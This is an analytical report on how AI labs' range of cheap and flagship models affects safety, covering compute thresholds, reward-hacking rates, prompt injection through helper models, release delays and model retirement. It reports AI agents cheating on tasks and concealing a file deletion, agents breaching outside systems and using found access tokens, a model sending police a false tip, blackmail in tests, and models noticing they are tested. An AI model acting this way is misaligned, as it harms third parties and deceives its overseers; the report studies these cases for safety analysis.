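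SB 53 has no separate rule for distillation. It counts the compute used in the original training run together with the compute used for any fine-tuning or other major changes the developer makes to an existing model. The flagship's compute might therefore count toward the total for a small model that a lab made by altering the flagship, but probably not for one it trained from scratch on the flagship's answers.

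New York's legislature was more explicit about distillation, as the table shows. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Where it follows California's definition, a distilled model is covered only if its own training qualifies it.

Suppose a lab trains a flagship model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, then spends 2 × 10²⁵ on a small distilled model, including the operations the flagship uses to generate the small model's training answers. The flagship is above every computing threshold. The small model is above the European threshold but at a fifth of California's. If the lab cut the small model's total by slightly more than half, it would fall below the European threshold too.

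Dropping the small model would not change the lab's legal duties for the flagship. The laws protect documentation of flagships better than documentation of small models, so a lab under pressure to save money could more easily cut testing of the small ones.

### Cheating rates and model size

Independent tests offer some evidence on whether small models behave worse. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, including one of "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of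 runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

The rates below come from Gray Swan, except those for Anthropic's models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
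| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Model size or generation could explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than Gemini 4 Neon. Flash is the smaller model, built for speed and low cost. It also belongs to an earlier generation, and Google may have since changed its training in ways that reduced cheating in models of every size. To separate the two explanations, Gray Swan would have to compare large and small models of the same generation, or successive generations of Flash.

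OpenAI's pair is a better comparison. Sol belongs to the same generation as Astra and costs a quarter as much, and it cheated only 0.3 percentage points more often. In 125 runs, the fewest consistent with Faisal's description, one more case of cheating would add 0.8 points, and a 0.3-point difference could be chance even with several times as many runs. Sol was also slightly easier to trick into helping with chemical weapons (2.3% of first attempts succeeded, against 1.4% for Astra) and biological weapons (3.3% against 2.9%). Fable and Opus cheated equally often. But none of these four models is its lab's smallest.

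Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. If Hydrogen is the smaller model, as the names suggest, this would be the table's best evidence that size affects cheating, but a name is weak evidence of a model's size.

Cheaper models sometimes resist attacks better than more expensive ones. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people tried to make 24 models break their rules. GPT-6.1 Terra, the second-cheapest class in OpenAI's line, did so least often, in 0.3% of attempts.

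Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than larger Claude models in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment in 2025, and Anthropic called it "by this metric, our safest model yet". But Anthropic withheld full results from another set of tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. According to a passage from the system card that Willison quotes, Haiku 4.5 often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem. If awareness of being tested also affected the automated assessment, some of Haiku's advantage might disappear in ordinary use.

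The results suggest that the developer and the generation matter at least as much for safety as a model's size. A lab can't assume that its small model is safe because the flagship did well, or that selling only the flagship would improve its average.

### Small models as helpers inside flagship agents

Good test results for each model separately would not show how the models behave when a larger one hands part of its work to a smaller one. A product manager quoted by Willison said that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Haiku 4.5 ran a helper that explored a customer's code and gathered information for the main model.

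In such a team, the small model may read the unfamiliar material. A web page or email can contain hidden commands meant for an AI model, an attack known as prompt injection. Haiku 5.5 resisted these attacks about as well as Anthropic's frontier models in tests of coding and computer use where the attackers adapted their methods. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through its screen. If a hidden command changes what the small model reports, the main model may act on false information without seeing the command. Testing the main model on the original web page would not reveal this danger.

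Cheating can also spread within a team of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with automatic checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

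Cheating also carried over to new work. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose a flagship directs ten helpers, each with a 4.1% chance of cheating on its part of a task. If they act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is

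1 − 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 34%

If each of ten helpers independently cheated at a rate of 18.6%, the chance that at least one cheated would be about 87%. If the helpers share a record of their work, as in Vaid's experiments, one cheat could lead to many more. A cheating rate that looks low for a single model can therefore be a serious problem for a team.

Vaid's experiments involved teammates, so it is uncertain whether a flagship would copy a cheat from a smaller helper model it supervises. The flagship might check the helper's work more critically or accept anything that passes the automatic checks. Testers could find out by giving the whole team a task with a tempting shortcut, or by placing a hidden command in a document that only the helper reads. They could then swap in a different helper and see whether the result changes.

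A shorter product line might reduce testing most for pairs in which a larger model directs a smaller one. Anthropic's four classes of model allow six such pairs, and without Haiku there would be only three. In practice the reduction would be smaller, since Anthropic mainly recommends Haiku as a helper for Opus and Sonnet. Developers who still wanted a cheap helper could pair Claude with another company's small model, a combination that perhaps neither company has tested.

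## Delaying, cancelling or withholding a flagship model

When testers find a serious fault in a flagship model that is almost ready for sale, the lab must either release it anyway or wait. Waiting costs money, but how much depends partly on what else the lab has to sell, so a lab with a good range of cheaper models should find it easier to delay its flagship.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose two labs each take in $1 billion a month. Lab A earns 70% of this from its flagship and Lab B earns 30%. Each finds a fault in an upgrade to its flagship and delays the upgrade by a month, but keeps selling the old version. Assume that the upgrade would have raised flagship revenue by 20% in its first month, and that customers who provide 2% of flagship revenue switch to a rival for a year because of the delay.

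| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue from the flagship | $700 million | $300 million |
| Extra sales missed during the delay | $140 million | $60 million |
| Revenue lost from customers who leave | $168 million | $72 million |
| Total cost of the delay | $308 million | $132 million |
| Total cost if a cheaper new model keeps half of those customers | $224 million | $96 million |

Delaying the flagship for a month out of caution costs Lab A more than twice as much as it costs Lab B. In the last row, each lab launches a cheaper model that is nearly as good as the flagship during the delay, and keeps half of the customers it would otherwise have lost. This saves Lab A $84 million and Lab B $36 million. A cheaper model is therefore worth most to the lab that depends most on its flagship, but a lab that has dropped its cheaper models has none to launch during a delay.

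The cheaper model also costs the lab revenue, because some customers who were content to pay for the flagship will switch to it. If customers who account for a tenth of the flagship's revenue switched to a model at a fifth of the price, Lab A would lose $56 million a month and Lab B $24 million. A lab that planned to launch the cheaper model anyway would bear that loss with or without the delay.

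It is hard to say which of these labs Anthropic resembles. Ramp's July figures suggest that delaying a Fable upgrade would cost Anthropic relatively little, but that a delay that also affected Opus would cost much more. Fable's forced withdrawal in June is a poor guide to the cost of a delay, because customers probably mind losing a model they already use more than waiting for a better one.

### Falling behind in a race

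A lab that waits may also fall behind its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

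If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed, and the race becomes faster and more dangerous. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

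Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AGI brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, whichever firm builds it, and the winner gets a prize worth 15. On average, winning is worth 15 − 20 = −5, and losing to a rival is worth −20, because the firm faces the same danger without the prize. A firm would therefore stop the whole race if it could, but if dropping out would only let a rival win, it does better by trying to win.

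In this model of the AGI race, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Income from small AI models is one such resource, so a profitable small model could make a lab safer in a race between two or three firms and more dangerous in a race among many. This extends the original model, which leaves out customers.

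The firms in this model also choose their balance between speed and safety only once, as Gan points out, so they cannot react to a bad test result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, and both firms risk ruin whenever the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. When the firms are level with each other, they both pause if they are only a little ahead of safety research and race if they are far ahead. They race despite the greater danger because pausing would mean giving up profit for the long time that safety research needs to catch up.

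Both models are about building AI, but a lab can finish a model without selling it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms put AI on the market. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. Firms can also wait too long, because each wants to learn from its rivals' mistakes. A lab with other products to sell can more easily wait and learn, though this too goes beyond the paper.

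### What labs held back in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Lab | What it held back | For how long | What it sold meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General sale of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it launched Fable 5 | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku |
| August | OpenAI | Some training and internal use of Astra and other new models | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work; GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September | GPT-5.6 models |
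| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, later also GPT-6.1 Terra |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Those organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Everyone else could still buy Anthropic's other models, so the company gave up only some sales of its best model.

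In August, OpenAI slowed development of Astra, then unreleased, and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

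On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work with Astra were still on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. It was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so the slowdown probably held back capability research more than safety research for a time.

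A second reason for the slowdown was that in July OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So a real incident, a worrying test result and a written rule together caused the slowdown. Nothing OpenAI published about the decision mentions its product line.

OpenAI still had other models to sell. In early August, it put updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, and two weeks after announcing the slowdown it discounted Sol for developers. On 1 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company would restrict the most dangerous part of the new flagship. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so the launch itself could have been delayed by less than 27 days.

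A delay also keeps customers on older models, which may behave worse. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran Sol without the safeguards it uses in production, so customers probably saw fewer such cases. But OpenAI was promoting Sol while it held Astra back, so on this measure the delay left customers with the less reliable model. Releasing Astra earlier, however, might have given attackers a stronger model.

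Anthropic has held back training as well as products, delaying one training run by more than a month to better protect its models' parameters. A lab loses little immediately from this kind of delay, because customers can keep buying everything already on sale. But cheaper products help less here, because any small models distilled from the next flagship may arrive late along with it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

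OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra when it was close to release. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had been aiming for an October launch in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain said the model had improved in other respects, such as "laziness", according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

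These faults would matter to paying customers, because a company that gives an agent access to its files wants to know what the agent did with them. Cancelling the model therefore protected OpenAI's reputation as well as the public. The case does not show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers liked but was dangerous to other people. The August slowdown is better evidence on that question, because some customers would have wanted a model that was very good at hacking.

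The cancellation also did customers little harm because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship than if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October. The new flagship then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, though this does not prove that the extra weeks fixed the problem.

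### Whether Sol made the cancellation easier

On 29 September, the day after the cancellation became public, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, it promised "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the flagship's token prices. This looks very similar to the cheaper launch in the example above.

Independent tests supported the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) placed the new model one point below GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general ability index and two points below it on its coding-agent index. At maximum effort, each task in the general index cost $0.72 with Sol and $3.26 with Astra. Developers who had hoped for a better flagship could get almost the same performance as the existing one for less than a quarter of the cost.

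In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), the programmer Manton Reece guessed that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper story to lower expectations before the conference, and he pointed to Jain's interview as a sign of this. OpenAI had already promised more than 20 launches at the event, so it could announce bad news on Monday and follow it with plenty of good news on Tuesday. If he is right, that would explain the timing of the news but not why OpenAI cancelled the model.

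OpenAI also had good reasons to launch Sol that were unrelated to Astra. The previous Sol was a week old and had disappointed customers, and Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5 at a much lower price than Fable. Reece mentions people who moved to Anthropic because of it. OpenAI would probably have launched GPT-6.1 Sol that week even if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed every test.

The two dates were therefore probably close because of the conference. Sol may still have made the decision easier, because the decision-makers presumably knew that a strong product was about to launch. GPT-6 Astra must have helped at least as much, since it was new, still on sale and more capable than Sol. Showing that Sol made a difference would require records of the decision, or a similar case in which OpenAI had no cheaper model ready.

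OpenAI's published results suggest that Sol, the cheaper model, did not have the same faults as the cancelled one. Launching it with those faults would have undermined the decision to cancel. According to *OpenAI 发布 GPT-6.1 Sol，性能媲美 Astra、费用仅为 1/5* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, OpenAI found that Sol followed explicit restrictions better and took fewer unauthorised actions in difficult tests. At low effort, its factual error rate was 7.7%, down from 11.4% for GPT-6 Sol. At every effort setting, its error rate was within 1.9 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra's.

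These results only roughly cover the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra failed. A model can get its facts right and still claim to have run a check that it skipped, so factual accuracy is different from honesty about its own actions. The comparisons are also with models that OpenAI had released. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, nobody outside the company can tell how much better Sol did than the model OpenAI rejected.

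OpenAI also looked at these behaviours in its next cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, has sections on respecting warnings and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. By then, OpenAI had released two lower-tier 6.1 models while its flagship was still at version 6. So a lab can hold back its flagship while improving its other models, provided each model passes its own tests.

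A good, cheaper model can also make the next delay less expensive. Every customer who moves from Astra to Sol reduces the share of revenue that depends on Astra, which makes OpenAI a little more like Lab B. But OpenAI earns less from that customer unless they use far more tokens.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

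Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic stopping on its own would not help anyone. The company also said that tests of dangerous abilities had given less clear results than it had expected in 2023, which made it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

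Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change but saw it as a bad sign. He warned that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without anyone ever raising the alarm. A promise to pause is also most useful when it is hard to keep. A lab that pauses only when it is ahead will carry on in a close race, when it is under the most pressure to cut corners.

The race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly supports both sides. In the model, as Anthropic argues, a firm can be worse off if it slows down while others continue. But UChicago News also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. On that view, Anthropic gave up a chance to influence its rivals. However, the commitment has to be convincing, and rivals had little reason to rely on a policy that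 Anthropic could rewrite whenever it liked, as it did in February.

Anthropic continued to hold models back after it dropped the pledge, limiting Mythos Preview only two months later. A lab can evidently be careful without a binding promise, at least when the delay is short and it has other models to sell. None of the delays in 2026 tested the harder situation the old pledge was for, in which safeguards might take many months while rivals kept advancing.

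OpenAI's August slowdown suggests that written rules can still affect a lab's decisions, since its framework required the company to act once it could not rule out critical hacking ability. But OpenAI can change the framework, and said in August that it would.

The reasons Anthropic gave for the change concerned rivals and the difficulty of testing, not how many models it sold. A broader product line would have helped it pay for a long pause but would not have stopped competitors from overtaking it. For long pauses, the evidence therefore suggests that competition matters more than the product line.

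### Keeping the strongest models inside the lab

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. They described models far more capable than any on sale, which had been hard to contain or control even in tests.

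*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options employees were discussing: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited access, and no longer training more powerful models. Neither company had announced plans to do any of these. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

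A lab can have commercial reasons to keep its best model internal. It can use the model for its own research and distil some of the model's ability into cheaper models for sale. It does not have to use scarce chips to run an expensive model for customers, and competitors cannot train their models on the model's answers. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so a strong internal model could help protect the company.

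A lab that withholds its flagship model still needs revenue. It would lose little if it earned most of its revenue from mid-range and small models, but it would have almost nothing left to sell if it had dropped them. Selling cheaper models therefore makes it easier for a lab to withhold its flagship, but also to keep developing powerful systems that nobody outside the lab can examine.

Withholding a flagship may not keep its abilities from the public for long either. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after Astra's release, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 caught up with Fable 5.1 even faster. If a lab kept its best model internal but continued to improve its cheaper models at that rate, customers would soon have much of what the lab was trying to withhold. Employees worried about a model's abilities would therefore have to ask for limits on the cheaper models too.

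Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Incidents in summer 2026 support the first point. According to Stanciuc, the OpenAI agents that got into an Australian Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July were test models, so they caused harm outside the company without any customer using them. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model's own mistakes or from someone who steals it.

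Internal use also removes some outside checks. Customers and independent researchers cannot report faults in a model they haven't used, and the public report that California requires is due only when a lab releases a model. Rivals would also know less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. If neither lab can see what the other has built, each has more reason to fear it is behind.

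## Updating and retiring models already in use

A lab can delay the release of a model that fails its tests, but it also finds faults in models that customers already use. Claude 3 Haiku stayed on sale for more than two years while Anthropic's tests and training methods kept improving. A lab that neglects its cheap models may do the most harm by leaving known faults unfixed.

### What a lab can change after release

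The most direct way to correct a model is to change its parameters by retraining it. OpenAI did this repeatedly with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model for a long time. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Retraining can therefore spread a new fault to every user at once, but a lab can go back to the previous version if it has kept it.

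Developers who build products on a model usually want it to stay the same, so labs also sell fixed versions. For example, Haiku 4.5's full name ends in its version date, 1 October 2025, and Anthropic lists no later version. Customers who use a fixed version benefit from improved training only when they switch to a newer model.

Labs can change the safeguards around a model quickly. In June 2026, a day after Fable 5 came out, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had reversed a policy of secretly limiting the model's use for AI research. A lab can add a filter to an old model just as quickly, but the filter's cost matters more if the model is cheap. If a filter cost $0.05 per million output tokens, that would be a tenth of Haiku 5.5's price for short prompts and about 0.1% of Fable 5.2's.

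New safeguards do not always reach older models. In August 2026, Anthropic had a new defence against competitors who train their own models on Claude's output. It rewrites the notes that a model produces between the steps of a task, so that they are less useful for training. The technology blog ai.rud.is (2026) noted that the defence applied only to Fable 5. That is sensible, because competitors have most to gain from copying the flagship. But Haiku 4.5, an old small model, does the rewriting, so Anthropic has to maintain it or test a replacement to keep the defence working.

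A lab can monitor any model it serves itself, however old. If it spots a new kind of misuse on its flagship, it can look for the same pattern among users of its small models. Whether it does depends on how it divides its staff's time.

### Whether safety fixes reach older models

Developers can fix a problem in new models while leaving old ones unchanged, as Anthropic's work on blackmail shows. In tests, models from the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed people, and Anthropic concluded that it needed better safety training. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test for this behaviour. That score deserves some caution, because Haiku 4.5 often recognised such scenarios as tests.

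Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 remained on sale until 15 June 2026, eight months after Haiku 4.5 came out. Anthropic lists only one version of each, so it apparently never sold either with the improved training. It may have reduced the danger in other ways, such as with filters. In this case the date of a model's training mattered more than its price, since the cheap Haiku 4.5 got the improved training first and customers who stayed with an older, much more expensive model went without it.

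Labs publish little about whether they will apply safety fixes to earlier models. Anthropic's model list defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, and it classed no model as legacy in early December 2026. The definition implies that an "active" model such as Haiku 4.5 might still receive updates, but it does not specify what an update includes or promise one. Software companies often commit to security fixes for an old version until a stated date, but Anthropic's list contains no such commitment.

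Slow updating also means less public information. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, so a product that goes a year without a successor gets no new card in that time. The company also publishes risk reports every three to six months, and in autumn 2026 it was adding more frequent reports on its models' behaviour. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), disclosed an incident with Haiku 4.5.

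### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not bar it from submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

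One of the pages described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page didn't describe the killer. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

The false tip did little damage because a spam filter unconnected to Anthropic stopped it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

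| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Haiku 4.5 submits the tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports other incidents, from its cybersecurity tests |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes new monitoring and a review of recent tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a further assessment of the cybersecurity incidents |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, on the day it launches Haiku 5.5 |
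| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The notification date comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), while Anthropic's own report gives 8 October.

Anthropic was already looking for misbehaviour during those weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August, describes an automatic monitor that stops a test when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. Staff had also run automated checks on records of recent tests of unreleased models, looking for escapes and for faults in the barriers around the models. Neither measure was designed to catch what Haiku 4.5 did, because it had been on sale since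 October 2025 and its internet access was intentional.

After finding the tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public tests offline, stopped others and began moving its internal agents to more tightly contained systems. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report when tested. This is a weak test, because its builders presumably knew those cases.

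Anthropic also said it was changing its training, which will help future models. Its other measures protect the public from its own tests and internal agents, whichever model they use, but do not change Haiku 4.5 for customers. A business that lets Haiku 4.5 fill in web forms should therefore tell it which ones it may submit.

### Whether the model's age or price mattered

Anthropic's other cases suggest that replacing Haiku 4.5 with a flagship would not have solved the problem. While looking for a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's software and used it to run commands on the server. Mythos 5 found access tokens (digital keys) in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the map's server. In another case, the model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.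 Both models were among Anthropic's most capable, and a weaker model might not have found the flaw in the university's software.

Telling a flagship model that a system is real does not reliably stop it from attacking that system. In its assessment of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic altered the record of one test to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. However, its instructions in that test were to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

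Anthropic explains most of the cases in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude meets an obstacle and works around it when it should stop. It explains the police tip differently. Haiku 4.5 seems to have been producing sample content for its task, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the immediate cause was an instruction that didn't rule out submitting forms, and live internet access turned the mistake into a real message to the police. A model of any age or price would have needed that access to send it.

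Age could still have contributed. Haiku 4.5 was nine months old, and its successor misbehaved far less in Anthropic's tests. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says the model's internet training data ended in February 2025, but a model does not need recent knowledge to recognise that a false murder tip is serious. Testers could separate the possible causes by giving a saved copy of the page to Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, with and without a ban on submitting forms. If only Haiku 4.5 submitted false tips, age would be a likely cause. If Haiku 5.5 also did but Opus 5.5 did not, size would be more likely.

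A low price might also matter indirectly, because it encourages people to use a model for repetitive work on a huge scale. Suppose a model does something like this on one page in 100,000. A hundred test runs would almost certainly not reveal it, but a million pages would produce about ten cases, and no human could read all the records. Anthropic has not published how many pages Haiku 4.5 visited, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

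### Why labs retire models

Retiring models takes weaker ones out of use and lets staff concentrate on the rest. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. A lab has to keep chips ready for each model, even if few customers use it.

In early December 2026, Anthropic had 16 active models, counting the Fable and Mythos versions separately. Dropping its cheap Haiku models would have removed only two of them, while keeping only the newest model in each class would have left five. A lab that wanted fewer models to maintain could therefore cut far more by retiring old versions than by abandoning a whole price range.

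When a lab replaces a model, its customers face disruption and have to test the new one. Suppose a company tries an old model on 2,000 typical requests, finds 20 bad answers, and adds a rule to catch each one. The replacement gives only ten bad answers on the same requests, but the company's rules catch just two of them. The company now has eight uncaught bad answers instead of none, even though the new model makes half as many errors.

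Released models can also be worse in some respects than the ones they replace. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Sonnet 5 but gave slightly more wrong answers. In a test that pressures models to say things they believe are false, Sonnet 5.5 held to its beliefs less often than Sonnet 5. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in some conversations about weapons. Customers who need a particular behaviour therefore have to test for it again when a model is replaced.

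### Notice and rerouting

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave 189 days for Claude 3 Opus, whose retirement it announced in June 2025. For every retirement it announced between December 2025 and November 2026, it gave 60 to 62 days, whether the model was a Haiku, a Sonnet or an Opus. Cheap models therefore got about as much notice as more expensive ones in that later period, but their customers may have less money to spend on testing a replacement.

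When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it on Anthropic's own platforms fail. This can interrupt a service, but the customer learns that something has changed. With V4 Pro, DeepSeek instead rerouted requests about four days after announcing the change. A customer who missed the announcement would still get answers, but from a model they had never tested. Rerouting may be better for a chatbot that recommends films, but a company that uses a model to check medicine doses might prefer an error message.

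Rerouting can also protect people. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations to newer models that it considered better at handling them, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users objected because the switch happened mid-conversation and ChatGPT identified the model only if they asked. A lab could keep this protection and avoid much of the confusion by labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

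### GPT-4o's two retirements

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it removed the model from ChatGPT without notice on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

OpenAI had safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. The model tended to agree with users too readily, and several lawsuits alleged that it had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. Keeping it available satisfied the customers who valued it most, but some of them may have been among the users at greatest risk.

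OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could have been hundreds of thousands of people. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API at that time. GPT-4o had once been a flagship, so unpopular retirements are not limited to cheap models. The case also shows that customers can delay a retirement that might make them safer.

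### Preserving retired models

Retirement can also make research harder. An outsider needs access to Haiku 4.5 to check Anthropic's explanation of the police tip. Anthropic promised not to retire the model before 15 October 2026, but that date has passed, and the company could now announce a retirement at any time. Researchers who compare generations of models, for example to find out whether small ones are becoming more honest, lose part of their evidence with each retirement.

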